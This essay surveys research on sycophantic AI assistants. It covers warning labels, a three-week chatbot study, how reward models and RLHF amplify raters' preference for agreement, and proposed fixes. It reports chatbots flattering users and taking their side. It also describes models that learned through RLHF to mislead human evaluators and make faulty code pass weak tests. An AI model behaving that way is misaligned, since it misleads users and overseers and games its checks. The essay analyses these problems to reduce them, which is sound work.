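Labels can work when they cast doubt on the evidence itself. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling posts that contained AI-generated images lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in the claims the images implied. Someone who learns that a photograph of an event is artificial loses her reason to believe the event happened, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is just as strong if an AI wrote it. Labels may also have little effect on anything besides belief,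 since Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy.

A sycophancy warning falls between these cases. It gives people a reason to doubt the assistant's verdict but doesn't refute its arguments. Suppose the assistant has told a woman that her brother also forgot their mother's birthday last year. That is still true after she reads the warning, and she may not think of the years when he remembered.

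### Three weeks with the same chatbot

People might learn from experience to discount agreement, even if a banner doesn't lead them to. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* includes the longest test so far. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers cleared its memory after each conversation and chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

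To create the neutral chatbot, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o write a reply and another remove any validating language. This makes it a better comparison than a chatbot instructed to condemn the user. At the end of the study, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. The ratings confirmed that the three chatbots behaved as intended, so participants as a group had noticed the agreement.

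The sycophantic chatbot's users did not become less receptive to it over the three weeks. They felt more understood than the neutral chatbot's users from the start, and the difference grew. They also found the conversations more helpful and reported stronger intentions to follow the advice. Their helpfulness ratings and intentions stayed flat or declined slightly, without the sharp drop that would follow if users had learned to distrust the chatbot. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. These measures cover how the conversations felt and what people intended to do, so they can't show whether users privately grew more suspicious.

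Some expected effects did not appear. The sycophantic chatbot's users were no more certain of their views than the neutral chatbot's users, and did not rate themselves significantly more favourably compared with the average person. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. This makes it more likely that condemnation caused a good part of the difference in Cheng's live chats. However, the two experiments asked different questions, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

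In another of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each kind of chatbot, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

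When people could compare all three chatbots, many seem to have chosen the sycophantic one for company rather than for an outside opinion. Mistaking agreement for impartiality may therefore not fully explain why people choose it. Ordinary users, who see one assistant at a time, may not realise that they are choosing company over an outside opinion.

### Why knowing about it may not protect people

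Even a perfectly rational user would respond only modestly to a warning, so a weak response is poor evidence that users are irrational. In the earlier example, a user is 70% sure of her claim and thinks there is a 30% chance that her adviser is a sycophant. One agreement raises her confidence to 82%. If a warning raises her suspicion from 30% to 50%, the same agreement should raise her confidence to 78%, only four percentage points less. If people's confidence had a standard deviation of 25 points, that difference would be an effect size of d = 0.16, close to the smallest effect the warning-label experiment could reliably detect.

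In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic ended up confidently wrong much less often than users who thought it impartial, but the risk remained. The researchers explain why by comparison with a result by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone she thinks at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without evidence she would acquit everybody. The prosecutor arranges his investigations so that they incriminate all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the people he incriminates are then guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, which is 60% of defendants. She does this even though she knows how he arranges the investigations, because his evidence is still informative and she has no better source.

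Real users may fall short of this ideal for several reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects what people think about the chatbot, while the chatbot influences them through how it makes them feel. Their warnings left users feeling just as understood, validated and cared for. This fits Chan and Sengupta's finding that people can keep a favourable impression of an insincere flatterer even after they recognise a sales motive. In the three-week study, feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people preferred to seek advice.

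Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments a chatbot gave predicted its effect on people's choices better than its flattery did. A general warning doesn't give users the reasons the assistant left out, which they need to correct for a one-sided list. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest changing the assistant's replies, for example by having it include several perspectives or ask questions before it validates anything.

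A warning could also do harm by making people feel that they understand the chatbot and can safely rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this possibility, citing research in which people given some insight into an AI system relied on its advice more. Their own results offer little support for it, because trust fell under both explicit warnings and participants' sense of being in the right did not clearly increase.

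An experiment under way at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy may help separate these explanations. The researchers vary how far a chatbot shifts its factual answers towards the user's belief and how much it flatters and reassures the user. They ask people how much sycophancy they recognise and measure how the chatbot's advice affects their judgement. If people who recognise flattery still follow distorted answers, part of the problem is which signs of sycophancy they have learned to look for.

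Another possible explanation is the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that a message influences others more than it influences them. Someone could believe a warning about sycophancy but assume it applies to other users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one reason their warnings had so little effect, but they did not test it. It can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the explicit warnings rated the chatbot as slightly less objective in their own conversation. They may still have thought that they were too sensible to be swayed, or that the chatbot happened to be right about them.

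## What undetected agreement does to preference data

Developers train later assistants using people's ratings as evidence of what a good reply looks like. If a user rates a reply highly because she mistakes agreement for fairness, her mistake can therefore affect how later assistants respond to other people. Training can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the assistant, though recent studies disagree about how much of today's sycophancy began this way.

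### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model gives every reply a score, r. The usual method of learning these scores goes back to a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. The training data record which reply each person chose, but usually not why.

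Suppose that a woman describes a quarrel with her brother and an assistant produces two replies. One is honest, and someone who judged only the quality of the advice would value it 0.3 more than the other. The second reply takes her side. Raters who don't recognise this as sycophancy count it in the reply's favour, by 0.5. (All these numbers are invented.) The agreeing reply therefore leads by 0.2, and raters choose it

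1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 55% of the time.

After 100 comparisons, a developer could not be sure which reply people preferred. The agreeing reply's share could easily fall between 45% and 65%, and the honest reply would win a majority in about 13% of such samples. After 100,000 comparisons, the likely range shrinks to between 54.7% and 55.3%, and the developer can estimate that the worse reply scores 0.19 to 0.21 higher. Extra data averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct an error that these raters all make in the same direction.

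*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem of undetected agreement, because a choice between two replies doesn't show whether the rater picked the better one or the more agreeable one. That is correct if a developer only collects more choices from the same people in the same way, but it is too strong as a claim about all preference data, since other raters might choose differently.

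Suppose that some raters recognise the agreement and penalise it by 0.5. For them the honest reply leads by 0.8, so they choose the agreeing one only 31% of the time. If f is the share of such raters, the choice becomes even when

0.55 − f × (0.55 − 0.31) = 0.50,

which gives f ≈ 0.21. About a fifth of raters can therefore cancel the error of the rest.

An even split still undervalues the honest reply, which should win 57% of the time. For it to do so, about 52% of raters would have to recognise the sycophancy and penalise it. Assuming that everyone who recognises sycophancy will penalise it is also optimistic. If they only ignore the agreement, 40% of raters must do so to produce an even split, and the honest reply wins 57% of the time only if every rater does. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, readers who saw more uncritical agreement in a chatbot trusted it about as much as those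 who saw less, so many raters may notice agreement without marking it down.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on such scores changes an assistant's replies. Ideal RLHF multiplies the original probability of each possible reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A higher β means the developer puts more weight on high scores and less on keeping the assistant close to its original behaviour.

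With a gap of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by exp(0.2β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training, from 50% | Agreement after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 54.6 | 98% | 36% |

The last row is equivalent to weighting replies by exp(r/0.05). At that strength, a 55% preference among raters produces an assistant that sides with the user 98% of the time. The right-hand column shows that the starting point also matters, because this kind of training can only amplify what the assistant already does. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears if the original model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes.

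Real replies are more varied than two types with one score each. Training makes the assistant more sycophantic on a given question if the average of exp(βr) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones, where r is a reply's score and β is the strength of training. When training is gentle, this is close to a comparison of average scores. When training is strong, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh many poor ones.

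A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee that agreeing replies score higher on average. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but that in the tenth it is so blatant that only 5% choose it. On the log-odds scale that the scores use, the average is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−2.94) ≈ −0.11,

so the correcting replies come out ahead. Raters who miss most mild sycophancy can still do some good by firmly rejecting the worst of it.

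Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of candidates. On the other questions, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer. All the questions had checkable answers, which should have helped raters to reward the truth.

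### Training keeps what raters miss

Preference training also affects which kind of sycophancy remains. Suppose an assistant can give an honest reply or one of two equally one-sided replies that agree with the user. One is full of praise, and 40% of raters recognise and penalise it. The other has a neutral tone, and only 5% of raters recognise and penalise it. Raters choose the gushing reply over the honest one 45% of the time, and the neutral reply over the honest one 54% of the time.

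If the assistant starts by giving all three replies equally often, then after training with β = 20 it gives the neutral, agreeing reply 95% of the time, the honest one 5% of the time, and the gushing one almost never. Its users would have far less flattery to complain about, but the share of replies that take their side would have risen from two thirds to 95%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this sort of selection in an experiment on factual errors, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. Then they asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right, giving them three minutes for a passage and ten for a program. The table shows how often these evaluators approved wrong answers.

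| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Scores learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Scores learned from people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, approval of all answers, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. The trained models had become better at choosing or inventing supporting evidence, and their faulty programs more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators had not grown careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

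This was not sycophancy, because the evaluators had no opinion for the models to agree with, but the experiment shows what can happen to a fault that raters struggle to see. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

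### What people's choices reward

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published the first detailed evidence that people favor sycophantic replies in real preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had collected to train assistants, and used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then built a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features. On pairs not used to build it, the model was right 71.3% of the time, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

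Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though people also favoured truthful replies. With other features held equal, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

The invented example assumes a larger effect than this. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, about half the 0.5 that agreement was worth to the raters in the example. If agreement were worth only 0.24, an honest reply that was better by 0.3 would still score higher. The agreeing reply would score higher only when the honest reply's advantage was smaller than 0.24, as it may often be when the question is about a quarrel and no one can say which advice is better.

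*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. The framing result considerably weakens the case that raters reward sycophancy, because in an experiment described in *FIGS*, only the framing measure distinguished sycophantic replies from warm but independent ones. Raters in these datasets may have preferred replies because they were tactful.

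In a larger audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta tried to distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved. They had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and rate each reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check on 299 examples, the model agreed with the majority of human labels about 92% of the time. The audit covered HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture differences in values, with annotators in five countries.

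| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was for agreement that users deserved, which training should not remove. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when a user made a valid factual claim, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 14 to 15 percentage points.

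But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, larger than for valid factual claims. It was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. As the stakes of the conversation rose from low to high, the overall margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

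The 2023 analysis tried to control for other qualities of the replies, but these margins don't, so a preferred reply may have been both more agreeable and better written. Even so, the differences between datasets are hard to explain if all raters share a fixed weakness for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that deserved agreement could do harm indirectly. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good and apply that rule to users who are wrong.

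Collecting opinions from both sides of an issue does not prevent this. Suppose half of the users say their brother was selfish when he was, and half say so when he wasn't. An assistant that always agrees matches the honest one in the first half and beats it by 0.2 in the second, so it comes out ahead overall. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about political or factual disputes, where the bias favours whichever view the user expresses and so does not cancel out.

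### Who does the rating

When people rate their own conversations, whatever makes them poor judges of sycophancy can directly bias the data. Chatbot Arena users rate their own conversations when they submit questions and vote for the better of two answers. Users also did this when they gave the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training before releasing an update it later withdrew.

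The crowdworkers who produced the HH-RLHF data were partly in the position of real users. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that they wrote messages on any topic that interested them, then chose the more helpful and honest of two replies to continue with. A reply might therefore flatter an opinion they had written themselves. But they were doing paid work, and many of their messages were probably less personal than a real user's account of a quarrel. The researchers also told them that lying isn't helpful, which may be why their choices rewarded truthfulness. They still favoured replies that matched the beliefs in the message.

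Sharma and colleagues tested outside raters, who judge replies to someone else's message, on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the imaginary user and explained why, and a sycophantic reply that defended the misconception as convincingly as possible. The crowdworkers did not, as far as the researchers knew, hold the misconception themselves, and they had to choose without looking anything up. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false.

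Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested outside raters on flattery that was easier to see. The researchers wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model wrote two versions of each answer, one more sycophantic than the other but otherwise as similar as possible. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so on average they showed no preference for or against flattery.

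Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason for caution when developers replace human raters with AI to save money. Unlike the judges, reward models trained on human preference data favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. But they often favoured different ones, disagreeing with the majority of human raters on 40.6% of pairs.

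Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mistake agreement for accuracy. Existing datasets can't settle this because they differ in topics, instructions and models as well as raters. A developer could test it cheaply by having strangers rate pairs of replies that users have already rated.

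### Missing the agreement and liking it

If raters choose an agreeing reply 55% of the time, they may think it is more accurate or impartial because they haven't realised that the assistant would have sided with anyone. Or they may know that it is taking their side and enjoy that. A reward model can't distinguish these reasons from the choices alone, so training reinforces agreement equally in both cases.

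A developer could test whether raters mistook agreement for quality or simply liked it by showing them how the assistant answered someone with the opposite view, then asking them to choose again. In the invented example, if raters had mistaken agreement for quality, they would now ignore the agreement, and the agreeing reply's share would fall from 55% to 43%. If they simply liked the agreement, the share would stay at 55%. A share below 43% would mean that raters resented the flattery.

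Earlier experiments suggest that both groups exist. Rathje's participants thought that agreeing chatbots were unbiased, which looks like a failure of attribution. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice of three chatbots, most picked the sycophantic one and explained that it understood them or was easy to talk to, which sounds more like a preference. People's liking for sycophancy also has limits, since Naveed and Fain found that making an assistant more sycophantic than its default did not raise its ratings.

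If raters don't notice that an assistant is simply agreeing with them, a developer can give them better information or find other raters, and everyone should be happier with the result. If they notice the agreement and like it, better information will change little, and the developer has to decide whether to give people what they choose. Someone who wants sympathy after a bad day has a reasonable preference, and an assistant that argues with her does not serve her better. The case for overriding her choice is stronger if she believes she is getting an outside opinion, or if the agreement would harm someone else.

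### How much of the blame belongs to preference data

A reward model can favour sycophancy without being the main reason assistants are sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on examples of instructions with good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and only afterwards train it on preferences.

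Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, sycophancy stayed the same or fell. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training. On the test of social sycophancy, the largest increase usually came during fine-tuning. For one model, the largest jump in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, when its developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

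Sharma's group had seen signs of this in 2023. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of several replies, two kinds declined. They concluded that earlier training stages probably contributed to the sycophancy, but that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have removed it.

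The newer results are good evidence that preference data is not the only cause of sycophancy, but they do not rule it out as one cause. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. The models were also small, and developers who optimise harder may amplify sycophancy more, as the table of β values suggests. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence. If raters' preferences made those larger models agreeable, the smaller ones may have become agreeable by imitating them. Fixing the preference data for a new model would then achieve little unless its developer also cleaned up the fine-tuning examples it learns from beforehand.

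### Choosing other raters

Having strangers rate the replies instead of users removes vanity and the personal stake. In the example, raters who placed no value on agreement would choose the honest reply 57% of the time, and training would then amplify honesty. This is plausible because outside readers in the studies easily saw which chatbots agreed uncritically. But Bharadwaj's raters were indifferent to flattery overall, which shows that strangers don't reliably mark it down.

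Strangers are less useful as evaluators when sycophancy is well argued. Wen's evaluators were also strangers, with relevant experience and bonuses for correct judgements, yet they approved most of the model's wrong answers to the reading questions after it was trained with RLHF. Experts with unlimited time would do better, but they would cost more. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are free, whereas Bharadwaj's group paid a dollar for each judgement and collected three per pair, so 100,000 pairs would cost about $300,000 at that rate. Wen's group paid up to $9 for a single judgement of a program.

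Strangers also lack information that users have. Only the woman knows whether a reply fit her situation or helped her decide what to do. A developer could have her rate those qualities and have strangers rate impartiality. Comparing the ratings would also show how much approval the assistant was earning by taking her side.

Choosing a more varied group of raters may also help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this because the preference for undeserved validation was small or reversed in Community Alignment. But they did not train any models on the three datasets, so their audit does not establish whether the difference would persist after training.

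### Showing raters both sides

Developers could also build the two-sided test into the rating by showing each rater the woman's complaint about her brother, his complaint about her, and the assistant's reply to each. Raters would then find it about as easy to tell why the assistant agreed as to notice that it did.

This works only if the rater judges the two replies together. If a developer adds the brother's conversation to the dataset as a separate item, the reply that flatters him will also get a higher rating, for the same reason that balanced datasets don't help. A score for the pair could reward consistency directly.

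Developers could label replies automatically in a similar way, as Jiang and colleagues did to train their detectors. Writing the opposing message is easy for a matter of opinion but harder for a family quarrel, where someone must invent the facts that the other person would mention. An assistant could also pass a consistency test by telling everybody "it depends" or by always giving the same wrong answer.

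### Waiting for the outcome

A rating given a month later could reflect what happened when the user took the advice. The nearest thing to a test of this idea is Wen's experiment with true correctness as the reward, which improved the model and made its mistakes less misleading. But running a program's full set of tests checks its correctness within seconds, whereas the results of advice take longer to appear and often never become clear.

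In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Later ratings would probably catch the messages that users regretted sending, but not the false beliefs, which most of the users who adopted them kept. Since users may never mention an outcome in the chat, a developer would have to go back and ask them, and those who replied might differ from those who didn't.

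Some outcomes are also ambiguous. If a woman takes an assistant's advice to stop speaking to her brother and feels relieved, her later rating will be high, but it can't show whether an apology would have left her happier.

### Correcting the reward model

Instead of changing the raters, a developer can try to subtract their bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it:

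penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average of exp(βr) for agreeing replies ÷ average of exp(βr) for correcting replies),

or zero if agreeing replies have the lower average. In the example with β = 20, the ratio is 54.6, so the penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, exactly the agreeing reply's lead. The assistant then agrees as often as it did before training. An assistant that was sycophantic to begin with stays that way.

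Shapira's group proved that this penalty changes the trained assistant as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing among several replies. Both methods need a program that detects agreement, and Shapira's also needs someone to determine when the user is wrong, because the penalty applies only then. If the program misses quiet agreement, training will favour it, as it does when human raters miss it.

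Bharadwaj's group corrected reward models by adding training examples. They took pairs in which people had chosen one reply over another, rewrote the rejected reply to be more sycophantic, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen reply to the rewritten one. They did the same for length, jargon, vagueness and list formatting. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with human raters on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and their scores on a general test barely changed.

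For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra examples widened that gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, but it is a failure only if human choices are the right standard, which is doubtful when people may have missed the flattery. The experiment can't show whether a reward model has become better than its raters at detecting sycophancy or just penalises friendly language.

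Public leaderboards face a related problem, because they rank models by the same sort of votes. In 2024, developers of Chatbot Arena published an analysis that set out to separate style from substance. The standard way to do this is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + c × (s_A − s_B)))).

Here s measures a feature of style, such as length, and c is the weight that voters give it. The leaderboard then ranks models by r alone. A control for sentiment would work the same way and should correct for some gushing praise, but it would not correct for a reply that calmly takes the user's side.

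A leaderboard also couldn't simply let s stand for agreement, because users are often right, and agreeing with them is then part of a good answer. The formula would treat some of that quality as bias and subtract it, so models would lose marks for confirming correct answers. To avoid this, someone would have to label which claims deserved agreement, as the Meta researchers did with a language model.

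### Written principles

Developers can also write down what a good reply is and have a language model apply the rules. Sharma's group tried a very simple version in 2023, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model for Claude 2 scored it. Using these scores to pick the best of several replies consistently gave less sycophantic results than using the unmodified reward model. On the 266 misconceptions, the modified reward model did somewhat better than the unmodified one but remained well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

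An ordinary reward model can fall far short of an ideal judge on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it produce 4,096 replies to each one. The ideal judge found a truthful reply among them about 75% of the time, but the ordinary reward model picked a truthful one only about 25% of the time.

Principles can also introduce sycophancy that raters never asked for. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The supportiveness rule rewarded replies that validated the user's views, and the social harmony rule favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

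They then trained a small Llama model under 20 such rules, and under 20 opposite rules that played each value down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others and 37.9% under a neutral rule. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points, and was still growing when training ended. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A developer who writes "be supportive" may therefore get a small, unintended increase in sycophancy, or no increase, depending on how the rule defines support.

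Rules have an advantage over choices because people can read them. Someone who sees "avoid contentious corrections" in a list of grading criteria can object and strike it out. The same preference spread over 100,000 clicks is much harder to find, particularly if the people who clicked did not know they had it.
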